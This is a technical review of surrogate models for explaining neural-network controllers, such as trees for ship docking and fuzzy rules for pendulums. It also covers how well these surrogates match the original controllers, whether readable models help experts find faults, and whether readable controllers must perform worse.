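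False alarms would be a practical problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that the network fails in 5 of 1,000 dockings, and that the alarm goes off in 90% of the failures and 5% of the successes. The crew would get about 54 alarms, but only 4 or 5 would be real. The noisy commands far from the harbour, the jumps between leaves and the irrelevant angle of an idle thruster would contribute to the false alarms. Comparing total forces instead of individual commands would remove those caused by the idle thruster.

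Missed failures are harder to deal with. The tree learned from the network, so if the network steers towards the quay in a state that the training data cover well, the tree will probably do the same and no alarm will sound. Gjærum and colleagues suggested such an alarm as a possibility and did not measure how often it would be right or how early it would come.

### Fitting the surrogate to the plant's response

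The docking trees were fitted to commands alone. Yin, Lam and Watson (2026), in *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation*, a preprint, add the plant's motion to the fit. Their surrogate is a set of fuzzy rules, each ending in a linear formula instead of a fixed command. To explain what a controller does from one starting state, their program works in three steps:

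1. It samples states near the starting state and adjusts the rules over 2,000 iterations to reduce the squared difference between the surrogate's commands and the controller's.
2. It adds samples from the whole range of states, because the plant will leave the neighbourhood on its way to the target, and runs another 500 iterations.
3. It simulates the plant from the starting state under each controller, adds the difference between the two responses to the loss, and runs 50 more iterations.

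The loss in the third step is

(1 − Σλ_d)·(command error near the start) + Σ_d λ_d·Σ_t (x_d(t) − x̂_d(t))²

Here x_d(t) is state variable d at time t under the original controller, x̂_d(t) is the same variable under the surrogate, and the weight λ_d sets how much that variable counts. The third step has so few iterations because each one requires solving the plant's equations of motion.

Yin and colleagues tested the steps on a cart that balances a pendulum, from 50 starting states with tilts of up to 40 degrees. The table gives root-mean-square errors. For scale, the control force reaches about 20,000 in the same units as the command error.

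| Fit | Command error near the start | Response error, tilt | Response error, rate of tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global fit only | 102.6 | 0.0228 | 0.0095 |
| After step 1 (local) | 5.0 | 0.0247 | 0.0095 |
| After step 2 (local and global) | 8.2 | 0.0034 | 0.0018 |
| After step 3 (with responses) | 2.5 | 0.0012 | 0.0010 |

The local fit's commands are about twenty times as accurate as the global fit's, but the pendulum's motion is no closer to the original. This is because the local fit is accurate only near the start, and its path drifts from the original's as the pendulum approaches upright. The second step makes the commands near the start less accurate but reduces the tilt error by a factor of seven, so choosing between these two fits by their command errors near the start would lead an engineer to the wrong one.

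R², a common summary of fit quality, would not have helped either. It measures the share of the variation in the commands that the surrogate reproduces, and a perfect score is 1. The fits after steps 1 and 3 both have an R² that rounds to 1.0000, although one fit's tilt error is twenty times the other's.

In the third step, the program tunes each surrogate to the response from one starting state. The reported response errors appear to come from those same starting states, so they may be a poor guide to the errors from other starting states. The improvement in the second step is more convincing because that step does not use the responses. The pendulum's controller was itself fuzzy, which probably made it easy for fuzzy rules to imitate. The third step also needs a model of the plant as well as a controller to query.

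*Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023) supports the general finding with a different kind of surrogate. It uses symbolic regression to find a formula that copies a network's commands on a pendulum task, then tunes that formula. Without the tuning, the formula scored a mean return of −1061, which the paper calls very bad. Even the tuned formulas lost reward when the simulator used a different numerical method to compute the pendulum's motion. Measured closed-loop fidelity therefore applies to a particular model of the plant, including the numerical method used to solve its equations.

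Yin and colleagues also explained a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to steer a small wheeled robot past three obstacles. On four maps with 100 local regions each, LIME's linear formulas reached an average R² of 0.24 to 0.29, and the fuzzy rules reached 0.74 to 0.80. The fuzzy rules reproduced the network's output much better, but they are also a much larger model. The stated settings imply three fuzzy sets for each of five inputs, which gives 3⁵ = 243 rules with six coefficients each, or 1,458 numbers, compared with six for a linear formula. For the explanations people read, the method retrains a smaller set of rules on the two or three most important inputs.

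The robot experiment does not test closed-loop fidelity. The surrogate predicts only the size of the difference between the two wheel speeds, which is how sharply the robot turns. It does not predict the direction of the turn or the robot's speed, so nobody could put it in control of the robot and compare its path with the original controller's.

### Why constant leaves cause rapid switching

A tree with a fixed command in each leaf is what control engineers call a quantizer, a function that is constant within each region of the state space. *Quantized Output Feedback Stabilization of Switched Linear Systems* (2014) warns that a quantizer's output may chatter, or switch rapidly, at the boundaries between regions.

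For example, with a = 1.1, b = 1 and k = 0.6 in the plant from the derivation, the network halves the state at every step. The best-fitting tree with two constant leaves, fitted to the network's commands for states between −0.3 and 0.3, outputs −0.09 when x is positive and 0.09 when it is negative. Starting from 0.3, the tree brings the state down to 0.02 in four steps. The state then goes to −0.07, 0.02, −0.07, 0.01 and so on, and the command changes sign at every step or every second step. The tree's command is never off by more than 0.09, and the two runs stay within the limit of 2ε. But under the tree the plant never comes to rest, and a real thruster with these commands would keep reversing.

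A third leaf around the target, with a command of zero, would slow the switching but not stop it. Inside that leaf, the state would grow by 10% per step until it reached the next leaf, which would push it back. Papadopoulos, Terraneo and colleagues (2017) cite a general result in *Switched control for quantized feedback systems*. If an unstable plant's controller receives only measurements rounded to a fixed resolution, no control strategy can bring every run to rest at the target; at best, it can keep the plant in some region around it. The same limit applies to a tree with constant leaves, because the only information it uses about the state is which leaf it belongs to.

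A steady disturbance can keep a loop from settling even when the plant is not unstable in this way. Papadopoulos and colleagues simulated a loop in which the error changes at each step by the command plus a constant disturbance of 1.2. A standard proportional-integral controller brings the error to zero. When they rounded both the measured error and the command to whole numbers, the loop never settled. No whole number cancels 1.2, so a command of −1 leaves 0.2 per step to accumulate. The rounded measurement stays at 0 until the error passes 0.5, and then the controller overcorrects. The measurement ends up alternating between −1 and 1. A docking tree with constant leaves would have the same problem in a steady wind if no leaf contained exactly the thrust needed to balance it.

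The pole-balancing tree in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a student project, kept the pole upright for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes, but it did so by rapidly reversing the force, whereas the network varied the force smoothly. The tree scored as well as the network because the reward counts only the steps for which the pole stays up. However, the reported swing of about 0.5 radians to either side cannot be right, because an episode counts as failed beyond 0.21 radians.

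Engineers can reduce the switching by adding leaves, which makes the jumps smaller but the tree larger. They can also add hysteresis, with a higher threshold for switching up than for switching down. *Discontinuities and hysteresis in quantized average consensus* (2010) reports simulations in which hysteresis stopped the chattering but, in one arrangement, caused a steady oscillation instead. Linear formulas in the leaves remove the jumps in the simple example, where a single leaf with the formula −0.6x copies the network exactly. The docking tree's commands still jump because the formulas of neighbouring leaves need not agree at the boundary.

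A surrogate may switch rapidly because the original network does. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021) reports that networks trained by reinforcement learning to give continuous commands often keep them close to the minimum or maximum when the reward does not penalize large actions. A tree with two constant leaves could imitate such a network fairly well. An engineer who sees a surrogate switch rapidly should therefore plot the network's own commands before adding leaves to the tree.

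## What can domain experts learn from a surrogate that single explanations do not show?

A surrogate shows an expert how a controller behaves across its working range, including the regions where its behaviour differs, the thresholds between them, and how strongly it responds to each input in each region. An explanation of a single decision covers only one point in one region. Some faults are visible only in the overall pattern, which an expert can compare with what she knows about the plant. People have found real faults this way, but experiments on whether readable models help people catch mistakes have been much less encouraging.

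### A surrogate as a gain schedule

Control engineers already work with controllers structured like linear model trees. In gain scheduling, an engineer chooses separate gains for several operating conditions, such as low and high speed, and the controller changes gains as conditions change. In a linear model tree, the questions identify the operating condition, and the coefficients in the leaf are the gains.

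The pole controller from earlier has three regions. While 2θ + 0.5ω lies between −1 and 1, its gains are 2 for the tilt and 0.5 for the rate of tilt. In the other two, the motor is at its limit and both gains are zero. An engineer can see from this that the controller responds to the tilt the pole would reach in 0.5/2 = 0.25 seconds at its current rate, and that it cannot push harder once this forecast passes 0.5 in either direction. If a pole leaning that far needs a harder push, the motor is too weak and a better controller would not help.

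This is hard to learn from single explanations. The narrow LIME fit at full power has two zero weights, which do not show the gains elsewhere. Near upright, LIME gives weights of 2 and 0.5, and someone who generalised from those would expect the motor to push harder than it can. To piece the controller together, they would need an explanation from every region, and they would still not know where each region ends.

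Single explanations can miss rare regions. If a region contains 1% of the states that a vessel passes through, 100 explanations of randomly chosen states will miss it with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Reducing that to 5% takes about 300 explanations, all of which someone has to read. A surrogate also needs training data from the region, but a program can process many thousands of states without anyone reading them.

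Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) argue in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* that a data scientist using local explanations has to check every prediction, whereas a readable copy of the model lets her look for faults in the model as a whole, if the copy is good.

A single explanation can leave out important information even when it comes from the surrogate itself. Gjærum and colleagues compute attributions for the docking controller from the formula in the active leaf and ignore the tree's questions that led to it. Suppose a leaf near the quay always commands −40 kN. Its formula has no coefficients, so it gives no attributions, even though the vessel is reversing because the quay is near. Gjærum and colleagues acknowledge this problem but warn that including the questions in the attributions needs care because some of them can be irrelevant.

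### Questions about states that have not occurred

Attribution and counterfactual methods start from a state someone has chosen. With a surrogate tree, an engineer can ask about a range of states at once, including states no test has reached.

Take the requirement from the hand-written docking program: within 20 m of the quay and above 0.2 m/s, the controller must command reverse thrust. Suppose that one leaf of a docking tree covers distances d from 5 to 20 m and approach speeds v from 0 to 0.5 m/s, with this invented formula for the forward thrust in kilonewtons:

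F = 2d − 60v

The thrust is forward wherever d is more than 30 times v, so at speeds just above 0.2 m/s the formula violates the requirement at every distance beyond about 6 m. The worst case is almost 28 kN of forward thrust, at 20 m.

The calculation is simple because a linear formula has its largest and smallest values at the corners of its region. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) describes the general procedure for trees that are themselves controllers. A program follows the questions down the tree to find the range of inputs each leaf covers, then works out the range of commands the leaf can give. This takes time proportional to the number of leaves times the number of inputs. For the docking tree with 100 leaves and five commands, an engineer would need at most 500 command ranges. For a surrogate, though, each range is only a prediction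 of what the network would do.

### Faults and redundancies that people have found

*TRIPLETREE* (Bewley and Lawry, 2021) presents a tree for studying controllers from recordings alone. Most surrogate trees group states with similar commands. This one also uses how much reward followed each state and how the state changed next. It records how often the system moves from one leaf's region to another's. A program can use these frequencies to construct a likely path between two regions, even if no recorded run followed the whole path.

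A surrogate tree with 450 leaves, built using 100,000 observations, was applied to a neural controller that lands a simulated spacecraft and was the best performer in a public collection. The landing problem is the same from either side, but the controller took a wider route from the right, earned less reward and sometimes missed the landing zone, after which it had to shuffle along the ground. It brought the craft straight back to upright after a tilt to the left, but after a tilt to the right the craft often swung past upright first, which control engineers recognise as a sign of poor tuning.

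An explanation of one moment in the approach from the right would probably not reveal this fault, because each thrust may be reasonable given where the craft is. The fault appears only in comparison with approaches from the left. An engineer who had thought to check for symmetry could have found it without a tree, by starting the craft from mirrored positions and comparing the paths, so the tree is more useful when nobody has thought of the right test.

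Bewley and Lawry's simpler example is a vehicle on a straight road with a wall at each end. A map of its controller's commands contains an isolated patch of states in which the vehicle accelerates towards a wall. In these states it can no longer avoid the collision, and because the reward function rewards speed, accelerating slightly increases the total reward before impact. The controller was exactly optimal for its reward function, so the fault lay in the reward function. The docking controller's designers also had to correct their reward function during training, and a map of this kind could show such problems before they occur on the vessel.

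Experts can also learn from a surrogate that a controller barely uses some of its inputs. In the TU Wien thesis *Rule Extraction and Feature Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Stieger (2025) examined an existing neural controller with 37 inputs for heating and ventilation in a four-zone building. Stieger extracted two trees, each at most six questions deep, one for the temperature, humidity and fresh-air settings and one for the choice of control strategy. Both trees begin with the carbon dioxide level in one of the zones, and carbon dioxide appears repeatedly further down. Attributions computed from the network's gradients also ranked carbon dioxide first.

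Stieger interprets the network as using carbon dioxide to infer whether people are present. The trees' thresholds fit this interpretation. The strategy tree first splits on whether the carbon dioxide level is above 446. If the unit is parts per million, that is close to the level in outdoor air, so this split roughly separates empty rooms from occupied ones. A building engineer could also see a risk, since a sensor that reads too low might make the controller treat a full office as empty.

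Stieger then kept the nine most important sensors and set all the other inputs to their long-term averages, effectively removing more than 70% of the sensors. The network still selected the same control strategy 97% of the time. Its settings changed by an average of 0.75 °C for temperature, 3.4 percentage points for relative humidity and 4 percentage points for the share of fresh air.

These figures compare the network's commands on recorded data. Stieger had no access to the simulator, so he could not retrain the network on nine inputs or see how the building would respond to the changed settings. A sensor may also matter only in rare conditions, such as a severe frost, which would barely affect a yearly average. The thesis identifies sensors that an owner might do without, but someone would have to test this in a simulator or real building before removing any.

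The two methods largely agreed on which of the heating controller's inputs were unimportant, so that case does not show that trees are better than attributions at finding them. They disagreed on two standard test problems, where Stieger could retrain the networks. For a cart balancing a pole, the attributions ranked the cart's position as the most important input and the tree ranked it last. The tree was right in that networks trained without the position did about as well as networks trained with every input. For a lunar lander, the attributions were the better guide. Across both problems, the retrained networks solved 45% of cases when Stieger dropped the inputs that the tree ranked lowest, 58% when he followed the attributions and 68% when he combined the two rankings.

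### What developers and seafarers need

The developer and the seafarer differ in more than the time they have. Gjærum and colleagues compare them in detail:

| | Developer | Seafarer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Good at analysis, but may not know ships | Knows ships, but may not be trained in analysis |
| Time | Can study one manoeuvre in a simulator for as long as necessary | Has to judge the controller while the vessel moves |
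| Risk | A simulated collision | Damage to the vessel or injury to people, including the seafarer |
| Other information | Little to distract from the explanation | Many instruments, plus the view from the bridge |
| Unusual states | Looks for them, to find mistakes | Wants to avoid them |
| Response to a mistake | Improves the controller | Takes over |

They designed one display for the developer and one for the seafarer. The developer's display plots every attribution, state and command over a whole docking, with shading where the tree's commands differ from the network's. The seafarer's display has to be readable at a glance, so it draws the thruster commands, total force and turning moment on a picture of the vessel. It also reduces the attributions to four bars. The program adds up the size of each input's attribution over all five commands, then combines the inputs into one group per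 bar: distance to the berth (two inputs), velocity (three), obstacle (two) and heading (one). It leaves out the contact flag.

This makes the display quicker to read but removes information that a seafarer might need. The program adds up sizes and ignores signs, so a long bar for the obstacle shows that the obstacle affected the commands, but not whether it made the vessel slow down or turn away. Gjærum and colleagues also warn that users may misread a long bar for velocity as a sign that the vessel is moving fast.

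Both displays present single explanations one after another and do not show the tree's regions or thresholds, so they lack the overview that makes a surrogate attractive. A seafarer in the middle of a docking would have no time for such an overview. It suits someone who knows ships and has time to study the tree, such as a naval architect, or a developer and a captain working through it together.

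Gjærum and colleagues recommended that developers and seafarers evaluate the displays, but no one appears to have run such a test. The closest evidence comes from two 2026 studies of collision avoidance.

For *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) surveyed seafarers and nautical students online. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, and about half of those were captains or officers of the watch. Participants looked at chart and traffic images, described what they would do, and then saw an assistant's decision with importance scores for rudder and speed. Most found the output easy to understand, but the median answer to whether the assistant had changed what they intended to do was "somewhat disagree". In their comments, participants worried that faulty sensors would lead to bad advice and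 that junior officers would stop judging traffic for themselves.

The researchers prepared the assistant's output themselves, and it was always correct. Most participants had also assessed the situations correctly on their own, so they had little reason to change their minds. The survey therefore cannot show whether importance scores help a seafarer notice a bad decision.

A smaller study, *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026), showed four experienced officers the manoeuvres proposed by a collision-avoidance planner, alongside the original route and an alternative manoeuvre. For each comparison, the display named the objective on which the proposed manoeuvre was most clearly better, such as the distance to the other ship. The officers found this useful, especially with several ships nearby, but their ratings also suggested a higher workload. In a simple encounter,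 one officer ignored the explanation because the drawn path was enough.

In one encounter with two oncoming ships, three of the four officers rejected the planner's proposal. They wanted to contact the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that would break one of the collision rules. The planner compares manoeuvres using seven costs, which cover collision risk, the collision rules, and changes of speed and course, but not communication with other ships. An explanation of one manoeuvre names a cost that affected the choice, so it does not reveal a consideration that the planner lacks. An officer who saw the full list of costs beforehand could notice what was missing.

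Unlike a neural network, this planner adds up costs that its designers named, so an explanation can simply report them. This makes the study a favourable case for explaining single decisions.

### Do people catch more mistakes when they can read the model?

Experts can use a surrogate only if they can read it correctly and notice errors in it. Researchers have tested both abilities, though rarely with controllers or control engineers.

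In their 2017 work on model extraction, Bastani and colleagues tested whether people could answer questions about an extracted tree. They showed 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning two readable copies of a model that predicts diabetes risk, one a tree with 31 nodes and the other a list of if-then rules. The questions included what change would alter a patient's prediction and which groups of patients were at high risk. Participants could skip a question if they had no answer within a minute or two. Bastani and colleagues report that the trees were at least as easy to interpret as the alternatives. They also found a problem with cause and effect in the model, and a physician confirmed it.

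Both copies described the whole model, so the experiment did not test whether an overview is better than single explanations. The tree was also small. Its 31 nodes included 16 leaves, each containing a single answer, while the smallest of the later docking trees has 100 leaves with five formulas in each. The participants knew machine learning rather than medicine, so they resembled Gjærum's developers more than the domain experts who might benefit most.

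Being able to follow a model does not necessarily help people notice its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw a formula with few inputs were better at predicting the model's output. But people who saw the formula were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

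Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic (for System Validation)*, studied a task closer to checking a controller. They gave 62 people sets of rules for an agent playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules were written in a formal language for requirements that involve time, and participants had to judge whether each set would keep the agent safe and let it complete its task. Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. They tended to accept rules whether or not they were adequate, and those familiar with formal methods were especially likely to be overconfident.

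A tree's leaves are much like such rules. Each is precise and easy to read, but it is hard to work out what they do together over a whole docking. If an expert reads the docking tree and finds nothing wrong, that is therefore only weak evidence that the controller is sound. Reading the tree is more useful when it leads to a specific property that a program can check, such as a symmetry, the sign of a gain or the largest thrust near the quay.

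These results do not favour single explanations either. The participants in the apartment experiments were members of the public working with a simple formula, and they had neither weeks to study the model nor a simulator to test it in. To settle the question, an experiment would give control engineers a controller with known faults, give some of them a surrogate and others attributions, and count the faults each group finds. None of the studies described here did this.

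### Understanding the copy instead of the controller

An expert who studies a surrogate learns about the surrogate, and the network may behave differently. She may find a fault that exists only in the surrogate, or trust a safe-looking rule that the network does not follow.

If she can query the network, she can use the tree to choose which states to test and base her conclusions on the network's own commands. The invented leaf from earlier commands almost 28 kN of forward thrust at 20 m and just above 0.2 m/s. She can give the network that state and several nearby ones. If the network also commands forward thrust, she has found a fault in the network and a state that reproduces it. If the network reverses, the fault is in the tree, and she knows not to rely on that leaf.

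Rules that look safe need the same test, because a tree can average away a small area where the network behaves badly, and nothing in the tree would draw an expert's attention to that area. The test requires access to the network, which the buyer of a sealed autopilot might not have.

Trees built from different samples of the same model can differ. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the diabetes model and compared them in pairs. On average, 52% of the corresponding questions matched with 2,000 samples per split and 67% with 20,000, compared with 22% and 25% for an older method. An expert who has read only one tree therefore cannot tell which of its thresholds come from the network and which from the sample. She can find out by building several trees and focusing on the thresholds that recur.

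## Does a readable controller have to perform worse?

A readable controller does not have to perform worse than a neural network, although on some tasks the readable controllers found so far do. Many people in machine learning assume that accuracy and interpretability trade off. This assumption combines a simple mathematical fact with an empirical claim that holds only for some tasks.

### What the tradeoff says

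Let J be the average total reward that a controller earns on a task. Let N be the set of all controllers that a network of a certain size can represent, and let R be a smaller set within N, such as all linear controllers. The best controller in R also belongs to N, so it cannot beat the best one there:

best J in R ≤ best J in N

A readable controller can perform as well as a black-box one. If the plant's equations are linear and the objective is to minimize a sum of squared errors and squared commands, the best controller of any kind is linear, so considering only linear controllers doesn't reduce performance. A decision tree with constant leaves would do worse on the same plant because its commands jump. The performance gap therefore depends on the type of readable controller as well as on the task.

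Training rarely finds the best controller in either set. Write s for the shortfall, which is the best J in a set minus the J of the controller that training found there. Then

J(network) − J(readable) = [best J in N − best J in R] + [s(R) − s(N)]

The first bracket is never negative, but the second can be. Suppose the best possible network would score 100 and the best possible tree 98, but training produces a network that scores 90 and a tree that scores 95. The tree then scores 5 points higher, even though it comes from the smaller set.

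A readable controller can outperform a neural network. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, used a small test task in which the right action depends on a combination of two inputs. A decision tree with at most 16 leaves scored 1,000 points, while a network scored 488. A second network, trained by a different method, scored 997, so the first network's low score probably came from its training and not from a limit on what networks can represent.

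Performance, or how well a controller does the job, is also different from a surrogate's fidelity to a network. The 312-leaf docking tree once took a different route from the network and still docked. Nor does a surrogate that performs badly show that readable controllers must perform badly. It was built to imitate a network, and a tree of the same size built to do the job without imitating one might have done better.

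### From Breiman's grades to Rudin's objection

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA put a chart of the supposed tradeoff between the two in its call for proposals on explainable AI.

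Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that models must give up accuracy to be interpretable. She points out that DARPA's chart of this tradeoff isn't based on data and has no units on its axes. It is also unclear which methods such a chart should compare. Comparing a 1984 decision-tree algorithm with a 2018 deep network would partly measure 34 years of progress in training methods.

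She argues that on data with meaningful inputs, such as a person's age or the age of a cable, simple and complex models often perform about equally well once someone has prepared the data properly. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods she and her colleagues tried on a fixed data set differed in performance by at most 1%. They improved performance much more by reading the models, noticing errors in the data and correcting them. She also compares COMPAS, a secret score for predicting reoffending, with three if-then rules. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors and the rules use only age, sex and the number of past offences, but their error rates were similar on data from one Florida county.

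She also argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot be perfectly faithful. If it were, it would compute the same thing as the black box, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user may not know when. She concludes that people should use an interpretable model from the start for high-stakes decisions.

### Many nearly equal models

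Why should a good readable model exist at all? Rudin's answer is the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose error is within a small tolerance of the best:

{ models f : error(f) ≤ lowest error + tolerance }

The name "Rashomon" goes back to Breiman, who borrowed it from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Because a data set is finite, many models that make different predictions often fit it about equally well. Rudin argues that if this set of models is large and varied, it probably includes some that a simpler function could approximate well, and so it probably includes a simple model too.

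Finding the simple model is a separate problem. Rudin writes it as a search for the model that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (size of the model)

With λ = 0.01, the search adds a leaf to a tree only if the leaf reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The exact search is computationally hard, and common tree-building programs take shortcuts. Rudin notes that when such a program performs badly, it is difficult to tell whether the cause is the program or the restriction to small trees. The two bracketed terms in the formula above represent these two possible causes.

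Rudin's argument is weaker for controllers in some respects. It starts from finite data, but a developer with a simulator can generate as much data as they like, which removes much of the uncertainty that makes the set of nearly equal models large. There may still be many nearly equal controllers, because a vessel can reach a berth by many routes that earn almost the same reward. Rudin presents the existence of simple models as likely but not proven, and none of her applications is a controller.

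Controllers with nearly equal rewards can differ greatly in safety, which is a more serious problem. One collision in 1,000 attempts reduces the docking controller's reward by at most about 0.1% of the possible total, so ten collisions reduce it by at most about 1%. With a tolerance of 1%, controllers with either record would be roughly within the same Rashomon set. A readable controller from that set might therefore collide ten times as often as the network, or a tenth as often.

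The objection that explanations are never perfectly faithful is also weaker when an engineer can check a surrogate's rules against the network itself, which a judge with a printed risk score cannot do.

### Linear controllers that walked

Some of the earliest evidence against a necessary tradeoff in control came from simulated robots. Around 2017, researchers commonly tested new training methods on a set of robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and many credited deep networks for the results. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, trained linear controllers on the same tasks, so that each motor command was a weighted sum of the measurements plus a constant. They compared the rewards with published scores for networks:

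| Simulated robot | Linear controller | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,668 |
| Cheetah | 4,149 | 4,800 |
| Walker | 5,234 | 5,594 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,482 |

On five robots, the linear controllers scored between 86% and almost 100% of the networks' rewards. On the swimmer, they scored nearly three times as much as the network. For these results, the linear controllers ran without the random variation that training adds to the commands; with it, they scored somewhat lower.

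A year later, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, found much better linear controllers with an even simpler method. It starts with every gain at zero. In each round, it makes a small random change δ to the table of gains M, runs the robot with M + δ and with M − δ, and compares the rewards r₊ and r₋. After doing this for many random changes, it updates the gains:

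M ← M + (step size / σ) × average of (r₊ − r₋)·δ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards in that round, which keeps the steps from growing as the rewards do. The full version also rescales the inputs and ignores the least successful changes.

The method found linear controllers for the humanoid with average rewards above 11,500, almost twice the linear score from 2017 and the highest reported at the time. The 2017 score was therefore far below what a linear controller could achieve, and the same may be true of other readable controllers that score poorly today. By contrast, in *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Random Search* (2020), linear controllers trained to imitate an expert did not become competitive on the ant and the humanoid in a reasonable time, although good linear controllers for such robots existed.

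These results are weaker evidence about real walking. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that the standard tasks start each robot in nearly the same position, so a controller can succeed by learning one repeating movement. A small push made the walker fall, and it could not get up. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) suggests that the benchmarks reward exploiting the simulator's approximations more than learning a sensible way to walk.

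The linear controller did worse than the network when Rajeswaran and colleagues made the walker's task harder by sometimes starting it flat on the ground. It learned to stand up and move forward, but its gait was less efficient. The best controller, which took weighted sums of 500 fixed wave-shaped functions of the measurements, is simple to train but hardly readable. Rajeswaran and colleagues concluded that the existing benchmarks could not be used to determine which kind of controller is best.

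A linear controller can also be hard to read. It has one gain for each pair of measurement and motor, or about a hundred for the cheetah and several thousand for the humanoid.

### Trees trained directly on the task

Trees are harder to train by reinforcement learning than networks. The usual methods follow the slope of the reward in many small steps, but a tree's output stays constant as a threshold moves and then jumps, so there is no slope to follow. Many researchers therefore trained a network first and then copied it into a tree, as VIPER does.

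*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduced SYMPOL, which trains a decision tree directly, without first training a neural-network controller. The tree always makes hard yes-or-no decisions when it controls the plant. To adjust the thresholds, the training program treats each decision as gradual so that it can compute a gradient. A neural network estimates future reward during training, but the finished controller does not use it. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) restates the method and adds that it can work with any gradient-based reinforcement-learning framework.

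Marton and colleagues compared these trees with networks and with trees copied from the networks. Each figure is an average over 25 test episodes, and higher is better:

| Task | Tree trained directly | Tree copied from the network | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Swinging up a two-part arm | −80 | −75 | −72 |
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 94 | 96 | 95 |
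| Swinging up and balancing a pendulum | −323 | −854 | −191 |
| Landing a spacecraft | −57 | −150 | 241 |

On the first three tasks, the readable controllers lose little or no performance. The directly trained trees are also small, averaging about 50 nodes across all the study's tasks, compared with about 290 for the copied trees.

The pendulum results show why performance and fidelity need separate measurements. The copied tree scores 663 points less than the network, and the directly trained tree scores 132 less. The copied trees could be up to eight questions deep and the directly trained ones only seven, so the copying program's size limit allowed a tree at least as good as the directly trained one. At least 531 of the 663 points therefore come from the copying, not from the limit on the tree's size. The remaining 132 may come from the tree's form, its training, or both.

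The gap for the spacecraft is much larger. Marton and colleagues note that their trees may not suit tasks with physical relationships between inputs, because each question compares only one input with a threshold. The trees are better suited to tasks with distinct categories. In one grid-world task that requires crossing a field of lava, the tree scored 0.95 and the network 0.76.

An engineer can reduce this weakness by giving the tree a better input. The tree in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* also receives the tilt plus a constant times the rate of tilt. One question about that sum draws a slanted boundary that would otherwise take many separate questions about the tilt and the rate. A proportional-derivative controller uses the same combination, so the tree is also easier for a control engineer to read.

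Vos and Verwer use a different training method, Decision Tree Policy Optimization. In each round, the current tree controls the plant for 10,000 steps. The program then works out which actions should become more likely and builds a new tree from scratch to match the adjusted probabilities. It keeps the new tree only if the estimated result improves. Rebuilding the tree makes it possible to replace a bad question near the top, which older methods could never do.

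They tested trees with at most 16 leaves on 17 tasks, using both this method and VIPER. In four tasks, one of the trees beat the better of the two networks, but only by about 1% or less, so it is safer to treat these results as ties. Networks kept a clear lead on two control tasks, balancing a pendulum and swinging a pole up from below a cart.

Larger trees reduced the gap. On the harder pole task, the best of six training runs came close to the highest achievable score with 64 leaves according to the text, or 128 according to a caption. On the pendulum, 16 leaves were enough in the best run, but trees of that size did worse than the networks on average. So a good small tree exists for the pendulum, but training does not always find it.

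### Giving up a stated amount of performance

None of these comparisons reveals the best possible score, so they cannot separate the two brackets completely. Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl 2+ε*, can do so for plants that have a known model with a finite number of states. Their tool builds a small tree whose value V differs from the best achievable value by no more than a chosen amount ε:

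|V(tree) − V(best)| ≤ ε

For a task such as reaching a goal without hitting anything, V is the probability of success from the starting state. The tool works in four steps:

1. It computes the best achievable value and a controller that attains it.
2. It discards the states in which the choice of action makes no difference, or less difference than ε. It also discards states that the vehicle will never reach.
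3. It fits a tree to the remaining decisions.
4. It removes questions one at a time and recalculates the value each time, stopping before the loss exceeds ε.

In the paper's example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site while avoiding obstacles, and each move has a 10% chance of sliding it south instead. An older version of the tool represents the best controller exactly with a tree of 33 nodes. The new version needs 21, with no loss of performance. With ε = 0.001, five nodes are enough, and a person can remember the whole controller: go up to the top edge, go right to the far edge, then go down.

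Kinská and colleagues tested the tool on 38 benchmark problems and counted a tree of at most 15 nodes as small enough to explain. The tool produced such trees for 15 problems at ε = 0, 28 at ε = 10⁻⁶ and 30 at ε = 0.01. Numerical problems prevented the tool from handling some benchmarks at ε = 0, which may explain part of the increase from 15 to 28.

This supports Rudin's expectation that good simple solutions are common, and the evidence doesn't depend on limited data. But some of the trees are simple because the problems are easy. At ε = 0.01, the tree for 18 of the benchmarks is a single node, which names one action and chooses at random wherever that action is unavailable. In one of the case studies, a protocol for coordinating processes, every possible choice leads to success.

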